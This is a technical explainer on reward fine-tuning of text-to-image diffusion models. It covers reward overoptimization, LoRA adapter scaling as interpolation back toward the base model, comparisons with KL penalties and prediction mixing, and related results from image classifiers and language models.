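# Scaling LoRA Adapters and Interpolating Weights Back Toward the Base Diffusion Model After Reward Fine-Tuning

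## Reward fine-tuning, LoRA adapters and the path back to the base model

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers first train the model on a large collection of captioned images. Many then train it again to make pictures that score well on a reward model, a separate network that rates images roughly as a human judge would. During this second stage, called reward fine-tuning, the score tends to keep rising even as the pictures start to look alike, become garish or stray from the prompt. One remedy that takes little compute is to move the model's weights, after training, part of the way back to their values before reward fine-tuning. From here on, "base model" means the model before reward fine-tuning and "tuned model" means the model after it.

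### How a diffusion model makes an image

Pretraining takes a clean image $x_0$, blends it with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the noise from the blend. A larger $t$ means more noise and less image. Generation then undoes what training did on purpose, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. With DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, the loop runs like this:

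1. Draw $x_T$, an array of pure Gaussian noise.
2. Give the network the current array $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$. It returns a noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$.
3. Subtract the predicted noise to get a provisional clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$.
4. Blend that provisional image with the same predicted noise at a slightly lower level: $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta$.
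5. Go back to the second step, and stop when no noise remains.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which works on a compressed version of the image and decodes it to pixels at the end. Only the starting noise is random in this loop, so the same seed and prompt always give the same picture. Researchers therefore use the same seeds when comparing two models.

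Some models predict the score instead of the noise. The score is the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, and it equals the noise prediction times a negative factor. Flow models predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which the array should move toward a clean image. In each case the network makes one prediction per step, and a small change in that prediction affects every later step.

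### Reward models and what fine-tuning does with them

Two reward models recur in this literature, and both start from CLIP, a network that maps captions and images to vectors in a shared space. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web app where people typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one. For a prompt $x$ and an image $y$, PickScore is the inner product of their CLIP vectors times a learned constant. They fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 examples to make the softmax of the two images' scores match the user's choice. HPSv2, introduced by Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) in *Human Preference Score v2*, has nearly the same form and loss. Its dataset contains 798,090 choices that hired annotators made among images from several generators and some photographs.

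On held-out choices from the app, PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind. HPSv2 reached 83.3% on its own test set, where two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. So these models predict average taste about as well as a person does. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than plain CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. *HPSv3* (2025) adds real photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev to the HPSv2 data, but the experiments on shrinking adapters discussed here used PickScore and HPSv2.

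Fine-tuning maximizes the average score of the model's own images:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\, r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $r$ for the training reward, the reward model whose score fine-tuning maximizes. Reinforcement learning methods treat each denoising step as an action and the final score as the reward. DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, is more direct. Because a reward model is a neural network, DRaFT can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image and backpropagate it through the sampling steps to the weights. Backpropagating through only the last step worked better than backpropagating through all 50.

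Reward fine-tuning raises the reward score, perhaps by too much. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the twenty generators listed by Wu and colleagues average between about 23.6 and 27.9 points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 26.95, and the strongest DRaFT variant raised that to 35.36, a gain of about twice the spread between the worst and best generators listed. The reward model's training data contained nothing like a picture with that score, so its accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on such pictures. A held-out reward, meaning a different reward model (or human judgement) used only for checking, gives a more cautious estimate of improvement. When the same method was trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose only to 28.70. Part of that gap exists because the two reward models score different qualities, but part of any gain on a training reward is specific to that reward.

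### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when the training reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic" with six random seeds. The base model drew six different scenes. After DRaFT training on PickScore, the same seeds produced high-scoring images that no longer varied in pose or background. A viewer might well prefer any one of these images to its base-model counterpart, and the loss of variety is visible only when the six are viewed together.

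Different rewards damage the model in different ways. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that preference rewards tend to push a model into recurring styles and colors, while rewards that check something verifiable often cause worse problems, such as missing or simplified backgrounds. In *GARDO* (2025), optimizing a reward for legible text in the image raised that reward but lowered image quality.

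Reward models also miss obvious defects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Their training runs used Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, but the pair test concerns only the reward model, so training any generator on HPSv2 does little to discourage such faults.

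### Why maximizing the average reward ends in one image

Jena and colleagues argue that collapse follows from the objective itself. Their proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, but the result can be shown without one. For a fixed prompt, let $p(x)$ be any distribution over images. The average reward $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$ can't exceed the reward of the best image $x^*$. If no other image ties with $x^*$, the average reaches that maximum only when $p$ puts all its probability on $x^*$. For example, if one image scores 22.0 and another 21.9, moving probability from the second to the first always raises the average, even if a user would have been happy with the second. An optimal $p$ can produce varied images only when several tie for the highest reward, in which case any split of probability among them is optimal.

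Clark and colleagues randomly switched off as much as 95% of a reward network's units during training, hoping that a noisier reward would be harder to exploit, but the images still collapsed. The same reasoning explains why, since the noisy reward, averaged over the random switching, is just another fixed reward function with its own highest-scoring image.

The proof assumes $p$ can be any distribution. A real network with limited training may never reach the single point, and the proof gives no rate of convergence. Still, Jena and colleagues observed severe collapse even when training could make only very restricted changes to the weights.

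They go further and conclude that reward hacking is not due to deficiencies in existing rewards, which Clark and colleagues had blamed. The two groups are partly talking about different failures. One is loss of variety, which can happen even when the reward has no flaw, since a perfect judge of single images would still leave the model with one excellent image per prompt. A better reward model would not prevent this. It would help with the other failure, a fall in the quality of each image, because that does require a flaw in the reward. *GARDO* defines hacking in this second sense, as a case where maximizing the proxy reward leaves the model worse on the true reward than the reference model it started from.

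### LoRA and the adapter scale

The restricted kind of training just mentioned is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for language models. A neural network layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a second path:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank (not the reward) and is much smaller than $d or k$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds 64,000. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model. Everything that fine-tuning learns ends up in $BA$.

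That makes the way back very simple. Multiply the whole update by a number $s$, the adapter scale:

$$W(s) = W_0 + s\,BA = (1-s)\,W_0 + s\,(W_0 + BA)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the base weights and the tuned weights, so scaling a LoRA adapter by $s$ is the same operation as interpolating between the two models' weights. At $s = 0$ the result is the base model, at $s = 1$ it is the tuned model, and at $s = 0.75$ the weights are three quarters of the way along the line from base to tuned. Layers without an adapter are identical in both models, so scaling does not change them. Three quarters of the weight change does not necessarily produce three quarters of the change in the image, because the network applies many nonlinear layers and the sampler calls it dozens of times.

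It is easy to set $s$ incorrectly in software because LoRA already has another number that people call a scale. Hu and colleagues multiply the update by $\alpha/r$ during training, where $\alpha$ is a constant chosen beforehand, and report that tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) calls $\alpha/r$ the "scaling factor". This factor is part of the tuned model, and $s$ multiplies it. The weights after shrinking are therefore $W_0 + s\,(\alpha/r)\,BA$; elsewhere in this text, $BA$ already includes $\alpha/r$. If $\alpha = 16$ and $r = 32$, then $\alpha/r = 0.5$, and an adapter scale of $s = 0.75$ gives a total multiplier of 0.375. Replacing the 0.5 with 0.75 sets $s$ to 1.5 and moves the model farther from the base.

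A second trap lies in the phrase "scaling the LoRA parameters", which Clark and colleagues use. The parameters are $A$ and $B$, and multiplying each of them by 0.75 gives

$$(0.75\,B)(0.75\,A) = 0.5625\,BA$$

Multiplying both LoRA matrices by 0.75 shrinks the update to 56% of its size, not 75%, and halving both leaves a quarter of it. Multiplying only one matrix by 0.75, or both by its square root (about 0.866), gives $s = 0.75$. A reported factor of 0.75 could therefore mean either of two quite different models, depending on whether it scales the whole update or each matrix.

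### The KL-penalized objective

The standard way to prevent collapse during training is to charge the model for drifting. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p - \log q]$, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a given prompt, the objective becomes

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

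and its solution is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a two-line proof. Substituting the definition of $p^*$ turns the objective into $J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $p = p^*$.

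The formula reweights the base model's images by their reward. Take two pictures that the base model produces equally often, with rewards one point apart. At $\beta = 1$ the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other; at $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times. Two pictures with equal rewards keep whatever odds the base model gave them, which is how variety survives. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) spells out the extremes: a very large penalty returns the base model, and a vanishing one concentrates on the best-scoring images among those the base model can produce. (Conventions differ. In *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a large value means a weak penalty.)

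Training code usually replaces the divergence between finished images with a penalty summed over sampling steps. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that adding such a penalty naively leads to a different distribution from $p^*$. Fine-tuning cannot change how often each starting noise is drawn, so it reweights the images reachable from each starting noise separately. A starting noise that leads mostly to poor images is still drawn as often as before.

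### Where the positions part

Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0 and raising $\beta$ from near zero to infinity both lead from a reward-maximizing model back to the base model, but they may pass through different models on the way. Scaling the adapter moves the weights along a straight line, whereas the path set by $\beta$ is a curve in the space of distributions. Much of the disagreement is about which of the two methods to use.

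One can interpolate either the weights or the predictions of the base and fine-tuned models. Averaging the weights yields a single network that needs no more compute to run than the base model. Averaging the predictions requires running both networks at every sampling step, but it acts directly on the outputs that shape the image.

Another question is whether a single adapter scale should apply to every sampling step. Jena and colleagues object that early steps determine the broad kind of image and late steps fill in detail, so variety needs protecting early and the reward can be applied late.

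A training penalty requires choosing $\beta$ before the run, and trying another value means training again, whereas a user can change $s$ from one picture to the next. Clark and colleagues tried both and preferred shrinking the adapter. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards, so the penalty had mostly delayed the hacking. If that holds generally, a penalty achieves little that stopping early would not. But shrinking the adapter after training starts from a model that may already have collapsed, and it can only produce models on the line between that model and the base.

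## The case for shrinking the adapter after training

The main argument for shrinking the adapter is that a developer can decide how much reward fine-tuning is enough after training rather than before it. With a KL penalty, each new value of $\beta$ requires a new run. A large DRaFT run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about eight hours on 16 TPUv4 chips, so trying five values of $\beta$ at that size takes about forty hours. Trying five adapter scales takes one run, plus the time needed to generate the images.

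The model with the shrunken adapter also takes no more compute to run than the base model, and changing $s$ between images requires only one small matrix product and one addition per adapted layer.

The best strength may also differ from prompt to prompt. Clark and colleagues found that a model tuned on human preferences sometimes generated detailed images even when prompted for a simple drawing. A user could lower $s$ for a plain sketch and raise it for an elaborate scene.

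If shrinking the adapter works, a developer can overtrain on the reward with little harm, because the user can scale the adapter down afterward. But it works only if some models between the base and the tuned model keep much of the reward gain while recovering most of what the tuned model lost. The evidence that such models exist comes from diffusion models, image classifiers and language models, though the best measurements come from outside diffusion.

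### How DRaFT trains the adapter

DRaFT comes in several variants, which differ mainly in how many sampling steps the gradient passes through. The most efficient is DRaFT-LV (for "low variance"). One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, draw starting noise for each, and run all 50 denoising steps with the current adapter. Keep no gradient information for the first 49.
2. Decode the result to pixels and score it. Backpropagate the score through the reward model, the decoder and the last denoising step to the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$.
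3. Add a little fresh noise to the finished image in its compressed form, remove it with a single denoising step, score the new result and add its gradient to the total. Do this twice.
4. Update $A$ and $B$.

The extra noising averages out some of the randomness in any one noise draw. It made training about twice as efficient as using the last step alone and used roughly 10% more compute.

A gradient from the last step is enough, even though the early steps settle most of what the picture contains, because every step uses the same $A$ and $B$. An update computed at the last step therefore changes all fifty. Clark and colleagues checked this by running the adapter for only part of the chain, and found that it had learned to do more than refine final details.

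Gradients grew explosively with the length of the chain, which probably explains why the shorter versions did better. After 10,000 training steps, the version that backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps scored 30.33 on HPSv2. The version limited to the last ten scored 34.31, and the one limited to the last step scored 34.67. (The last five did slightly better still, at 35.00.)

The large-scale runs used rank 32, 10,000 training steps, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002. The adapter covered the feedforward and cross-attention layers of the denoising network and left the text encoder and image decoder unchanged. Even the "full-strength" DRaFT model was trained with a mild pull toward the base weights, because the optimizer applied weight decay of 0.1, which pushes $A$ and $B$ toward zero. This did not prevent overfitting to the reward, so Clark and colleagues looked for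 something stronger.

### What the scaled images showed

Clark and colleagues show series of images from two adapters, one trained on HPSv2 and the other on PickScore, as the multiplier on the LoRA weights changes. The images move gradually from the look of Stable Diffusion to the look of the tuned model. The researchers call this a smooth interpolation and suggest that the LoRA scale could become an everyday control like guidance strength, the existing setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image.

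These series are pictures without measured curves. They give no reward at each multiplier, and no measure of variety or realism. Variety is the more serious gap, because a series does not compare many seeds for the same prompt. A picture could lose its garish colors at $s = 0.6$ while the model still gave everyone the same pose. (Clark and colleagues did plot a held-out reward when they compared scaling with a KL penalty and early stopping.)

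The best-known use of the method is Clark and colleagues' showcase model, which they trained with DRaFT-LV for about twice as long as the other large runs. The reward was the sum of 10 times PickScore, 2 times HPSv2 and 0.05 times the LAION aesthetic score, which rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. The three rewards have gradients of very different sizes, so the weights don't rank them by importance. Clark and colleagues chose the weights by trying a few values and looking at the samples. The trained model almost always generated "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time.

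Clark and colleagues multiplied the showcase model's LoRA weights by 0.75 for its gallery, to reduce overfitting to the reward. Two other galleries show models trained on HPSv2 alone and on PickScore alone, and they describe both models as overfit, with less diversity and less photorealism. The galleries don't isolate the effect of scaling, because the showcase model also had a different reward, a different DRaFT variant and a longer run, and its gallery compares it only with the base model, not with the same adapter at full strength.

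It is also unclear whether the 0.75 multiplied the product $BA$ or each matrix separately, which would make $s$ about 0.56. Clark and colleagues describe scaling the LoRA "weights" or "parameters" and compare this to interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but both descriptions fit either reading. Their code would settle the question, but *SHORTFT* (2025), a later method for the same task, notes that DRaFT-LV was not open source.

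Whether the multiplier applied to each matrix hardly matters for the image series. If it did, each picture's effective scale is the square of its labeled value, which changes only the spacing along the line. But a developer who wants to reproduce the showcase setting should try 0.56 (0.75 squared) as well as 0.75.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Clark and colleagues' image series includes no measurements, but they compare LoRA scaling to a method called WiSE-FT, for which measurements exist. The WiSE-FT paper, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), starts from CLIP. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it can classify images it was never specifically trained to classify, by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, makes it better at ImageNet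 but worse at recognizing the same objects in sketches, sculptures or unusual settings.

To remedy this, they interpolated between all the weights of the two models, not just those of a low-rank adapter. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the largest CLIP model in their main experiments. The "shifted" column averages accuracy over five test sets that differ from ImageNet in style, setting or difficulty.

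| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ($s = 0$) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned ($s = 1$) | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway ($s = 0.5$) | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Best $s$ for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

Fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.8 on test sets with distribution shift. Moving the weights halfway back to the base model's produced a model that scored higher than both the base and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on the shifted sets.

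A natural baseline for the halfway model is to pick one of the two models at random for each image, which gives the average of their accuracies, 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. The halfway model beat this baseline by more than five points on both. Wortsman and colleagues found that, at every value of $s$ they show, the interpolated model did at least as well as the matching weighted average of the two models' accuracies, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. This property is called linear mode connectivity.

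Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points typically gives a classifier no better than chance. The usual explanation for why interpolating between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works is that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays in a region where straight lines between solutions pass through good models. The two models also had different strengths. In a simpler experiment that fine-tuned only the last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on most of the shifted sets and the fine-tuned one was more confident on ImageNet, so the combined prediction tended to follow whichever model was more accurate on that data.

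WiSE-FT also supports the claim that adjusting the weights after training works better than tuning the training run. Models trained with two different learning rates could score within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would not have known which rate to choose. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings, and also tried penalizing the squared distance between the new weights and the old. None of these matched the best curve they got by varying $s$, though other forms of weight averaging did, such as a running average of the weights during training. They recommend $s = 0.5$ when nothing better is known.

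This result is only partly comparable to reward fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy corresponds to the training reward, and accuracy on the shifted sets corresponds to everything the reward fails to measure. In both cases the base model can already do the task; otherwise, interpolating toward it would be pointless. But a very high HPSv2 score may partly reflect the reward model's mistakes, whereas the fine-tuned classifier did not gain accuracy by exploiting a flaw in its score. For a heavily tuned diffusion model, we should expect the training reward to fall as $s$ decreases, ideally slowly.

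A classifier also returns one label after a single pass through the network, while a diffusion model feeds its output back in dozens of times. Classification accuracy doesn't measure anything like the variety of a diffusion model's samples. The classifier results make it plausible that useful models lie on the line between the base and fine-tuned weights, but they are little help in predicting where on that line a diffusion model would recover its variety.

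### Interpolating language models back toward their starting point

Language models are a closer match in one respect, because they too overoptimize the learned rewards they are tuned on. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, applied the WiSE-FT step to these models under the name "linear interpolation towards initialization". Their initialization is the model after it has learned to follow instructions from examples but before reward fine-tuning.

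They tuned two copies of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, on the reward. Each copy had a KL penalty that measured drift from a running average of its own weights. They then merged the two copies and interpolated from the merged model back toward the starting model, at $s$ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (they write $\eta$ for $s$). For each model they plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the starting model.

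As $s$ fell, the KL divergence fell proportionally faster than the reward. Near the starting point this is what simple calculus predicts. Let $\delta$ be the total change in the weights. The divergence is zero at $s = 0$ and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero and the leading term is quadratic. The reward has no such constraint, so its leading term is usually linear:

$$\mathrm{KL}(s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad r(s) - r(0) \approx s\,\nabla r \cdot \delta$$

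Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output distribution responds to small changes in the weights, and $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the average reward. In this approximation, halving $s$ keeps half the reward gain but only a quarter of the divergence. The same would hold along almost any smooth path from the starting point, including the one training took, so this tradeoff alone doesn't favor interpolation over stopping the run early.

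At the same divergence, the interpolated models had higher reward than the checkpoints along the training runs. Together they formed a better Pareto front, the set of models that no other available model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Longer training also helped at low divergence, provided $s$ was smaller afterwards. This supports the overshoot-and-back-off strategy, since it suggests that a long run can be worthwhile even for someone who will use only a fraction of its update.

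Two things limit what this result shows about a single LoRA adapter. First, the interpolated line ended at a merged model, and the fronts improved as Ramé and colleagues merged more copies, up to five, so some of the advantage over the training runs may come from merging. Second, the plot shows the training reward, which they say tracks human preference well only when the model stays near its starting point. They used their largest reward model for training, so they had no stronger one to check the results.

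They also compared answers side by side with those of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, scoring a tie as zero and a much better answer as 1.5. The model from one round of all three stages scored 0.13, against 0.07 for a single run with the running-average penalty. Repeating the procedure, with each new round starting from the interpolated model at $s = 0.3$, raised the score to 0.18 by the third round, after which it stopped improving. These scores are for the full procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of interpolation.

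Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the interpolation step on its own in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They tuned a small language model (410 million parameters) over four rounds. In each round, they trained a new reward model (70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs) on comparisons of the latest outputs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labeled the comparisons, and its "gold" score measured whether the language model had really improved.

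They compared three ways to start each new round:

- go back to the original model from before any reward fine-tuning;
- continue from the last tuned model;
- interpolate between the last tuned model and the point where its round had started.

Training that continued from the last tuned model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Interpolation did better, improving steadily each round, but it never caught up with restarting from the original model. It also failed to recover the random seeds in which the first rounds had overoptimized most severely. Interpolation worked substantially better with the larger reward model, perhaps because larger reward models are harder to exploit and so there is less overoptimization to undo.

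This is the least encouraging result for the method, and it deserves some weight because it comes from a setting with both real overoptimization and an independent judge. The setup differs somewhat from shrinking a diffusion adapter, however. Wolf and colleagues resumed training from the interpolated weights, while a user of a diffusion adapter stops there and generates images. Each round also interpolated toward that round's own starting point, which had itself moved away from the original model, whereas a LoRA user can always recover the original model by setting $s = 0$. Still, the failed seeds suggest that interpolating part of the way back does not reliably fix a badly overoptimized model, and that it is better to stop training before overoptimization becomes that severe.

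### The scales that later diffusion work has used

*SHORTFT* adopted DRaFT's practice almost unchanged. It uses a few-step diffusion model to shorten the sampling chain, so that the reward can train the early steps that DRaFT-LV supervises only indirectly. Its supplement shows scaling series for HPSv2 and PickScore adapters on four prompts, again as images without measurements, and reports a seamless transition from the base model to the tuned one. For its main galleries, it also multiplies the LoRA weights by 0.75, giving the same reason as DRaFT in nearly the same words. The two papers therefore probably did not arrive at 0.75 independently, and *SHORTFT* is equally unclear about what the number multiplies.

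The same supplement reports an HPSv2 score of 35.97, or 36.27 when a round of DRaFT-LV follows, but does not give the adapter scale for either. If those scores come from the full-strength adapter, they were measured on a different model from the one that produced the galleries. Anyone comparing reward fine-tuning methods would want scores and images from the same value of $s$.

Public model releases also include adapter settings. Alibaba PAI's *CogVideoX Fun V1.1 Reward LoRAs* are adapters for a video diffusion model, including one trained on version 2.1 of the HPS reward. According to the release notes, the developers used a LoRA weight of 0.7, which is less than full strength, for all the demonstration videos. The sample code uses the same value.

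A later release, Alibaba PAI's *Wan2.2-Fun-Reward-LoRAs*, includes an adapter with rank 128 and $\alpha = 64$, so the factor $\alpha/r$ from training is already 0.5. GitCode's *Wan2.2 Fun Reward LoRAs*, a port of these adapters to a different kind of chip, sets the LoRA weight to 0.55 and recommends 0.5 to 0.55. If the loading code follows the usual convention, this weight is an adapter scale that multiplies the training factor. Because the recommendation comes from the port, it is weak evidence of what the original developers would advise.

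The Wan2.2 base model splits denoising between two networks, one for the noisy early steps and one for the cleaner late steps. The port loads a separate adapter for each, with its own scale setting, and gives both the same value. A user could instead turn down the early adapter to protect variety in layout and leave the late one strong. This partly answers the objection of Jena and colleagues that a single scale treats all sampling steps alike.

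These settings run from about 0.5 to 0.75, so several people who looked at the output of reward adapters preferred them at less than full strength. That doesn't establish that a scaled-down adapter beats a model trained more gently in the first place.

By 2026 researchers were also using the adapter scale to measure the trade-off that the earlier image series had only shown visually. Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, compared several fine-tuning methods by plotting reward against FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones (lower is better). Most methods need a separate training run, with a different reward weight, for each point on the plot. For DRaFT with LoRA, they instead varied the "LoRA weighting coefficients", which most naturally means the adapter scale. Each evaluation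 used 50,000 generated images.

In the comparison by Jacq and colleagues, shrinking the adapter was not enough on its own. They worked with distilled models, which compress sampling into eight steps or even two, and DRaFT produced much better images when they added a penalty on the squared difference between the tuned and original predictions. They traced that version's front by fixing the best LoRA coefficient and varying the strength of the penalty, so it used both remedies. Their own method, which has a more elaborate penalty, did better still on every reward they compared. A two-step model is very different from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its fifty steps, and may well be more sensitive to changes to its weights.

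## The case for mixing the two models' predictions instead of their weights

Shrinking an adapter sets the model's weights before sampling starts. Researchers who think this is the wrong way to return to the base model argue that it is better to interpolate the predictions than the weights, by running the base model and the tuned model on the same noisy image and averaging their outputs. They also argue that the balance should shift during sampling, with the base model dominant early and the tuned model dominant late.

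These claims are independent. A sampler can average predictions with a constant weight, or it can change the adapter scale from step to step without averaging any predictions. The best-known comparison with adapter scaling both averages predictions and varies the weight across steps, so it is hard to tell which change produced its result.

### Averaging the predictions at each step

Prediction mixing changes one line of the sampling loop. Both models receive the same noisy image, prompt and step number, and the sampler uses

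$$\epsilon_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}$$

where it would otherwise use a single noise prediction. Setting $w = 0$ gives the base model, $w = 1$ gives the tuned model, and a value above 1 exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. The same formula works for scores and velocities.

Image generators already mix two predictions in classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make an image follow its prompt. The sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then extrapolates from the prediction without the prompt past the one with it. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, adapted this idea by using the base model's prediction in place of the one without the prompt and the tuned model's prediction in place of the one with it.

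If a network's prediction were a linear function of its weights, mixing predictions with weight $w$ and scaling the adapter by $s = w$ would give identical images. Real networks are close to linear for small enough changes in the weights, so the choice between the two methods should matter most for a heavily tuned model.

### From mixed scores to a different KL penalty

Unlike weight interpolation, prediction mixing gives an explicit formula for the sampler's target distribution. The derivation takes three steps.

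1. Each score is the gradient of a log-density, so a weighted sum of two scores is the gradient of a weighted sum of log-densities:

$$(1-w)\nabla\log p_{\text{base},t} + w\,\nabla\log p_{\text{tuned},t} = \nabla \log\!\big(p_{\text{base},t}^{\,1-w}\;p_{\text{tuned},t}^{\,w}\big)$$

2. As the noise goes to zero, the two densities become those of finished images. The last steps of sampling therefore point toward a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{base}}^{1-w}\,p_{\text{tuned}}^{w}$, which is a weighted geometric average of the two models.

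3. Suppose that fine-tuning used a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ and reached the exact optimum, so that $p_{\text{tuned}} \propto p_{\text{base}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting this gives

$$p_{\text{base}}^{1-w}\,p_{\text{tuned}}^{w} \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r}{\beta}\right) = p_{\text{base}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/w}\right)$$

This is the optimum for a KL coefficient of $\beta/w$, so $w = 0.5$ has the same effect as doubling the coefficient. Suppose two pictures are equally common under the base model and their rewards differ by one point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the fine-tuned model should produce the better one about 22,000 times as often as the other, and mixing at $w = 0.5$ should reduce that ratio to about 150. If the formula holds, a developer can train once and then choose any KL coefficient at sampling time.

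Jin and colleagues also reach the mixing formula from another direction, and this version applies more widely. A common way to steer a diffusion model is to add the gradient of a reward to the base model's score at every step. They define an implicit reward from the two models themselves:

$$R_t(x_t) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned},t}(x_t)}{p_{\text{base},t}(x_t)}$$

The gradient of the tuned model's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the difference between the tuned and base scores, so adding a multiple of it to the base score is the same as mixing the two models' predictions. Any tuned model has an implicit reward, whether or not it reached the KL optimum. But this reward reflects whatever fine-tuning taught the model, including how to exploit any flaws it found in the reward model. Lowering the mixing weight $w$ scales down everything fine-tuning taught the model, the useful changes along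 with the exploits.

### A one-dimensional test

Jin and colleagues checked the formula on a flow model that generates single numbers instead of images. The base distribution has two peaks, with 70% of the probability around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. The reward is $r(x) = 0.1x$, which mildly favors larger numbers. They fine-tuned the model at $\beta = 0.3$ with a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. They then sampled at several values of $w$ and drew the theoretical curve over each set of samples.

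The theory predicts that the proportions will flip at $w = 1$, with about 70% of the samples in the right-hand hump. The split should be about even at $w = 0.5$, and about 93% of the samples should lie on the right at $w = 2$. The samples matched the theoretical curves closely.

This is good evidence that the algebra works, but only in a very easy case. A linear reward shifts a Gaussian without narrowing it, and for two Gaussians of equal width, mixed scores are exactly right at every noise level. Reward overoptimization in images, however, makes the tuned distribution much narrower than the base one.

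### Where the derivation breaks down

Jin and colleagues concede that sampling with mixed scores does not guarantee samples from the intended distribution, a problem they inherit from classifier-free guidance. It arises because adding noise and taking a geometric average do not commute. The correct score at noise level $t$ comes from averaging the two clean distributions and then adding noise, whereas the mixed score comes from adding noise to each distribution and then averaging. The two scores agree only as the noise disappears, so the early sampling steps use an incorrect score.

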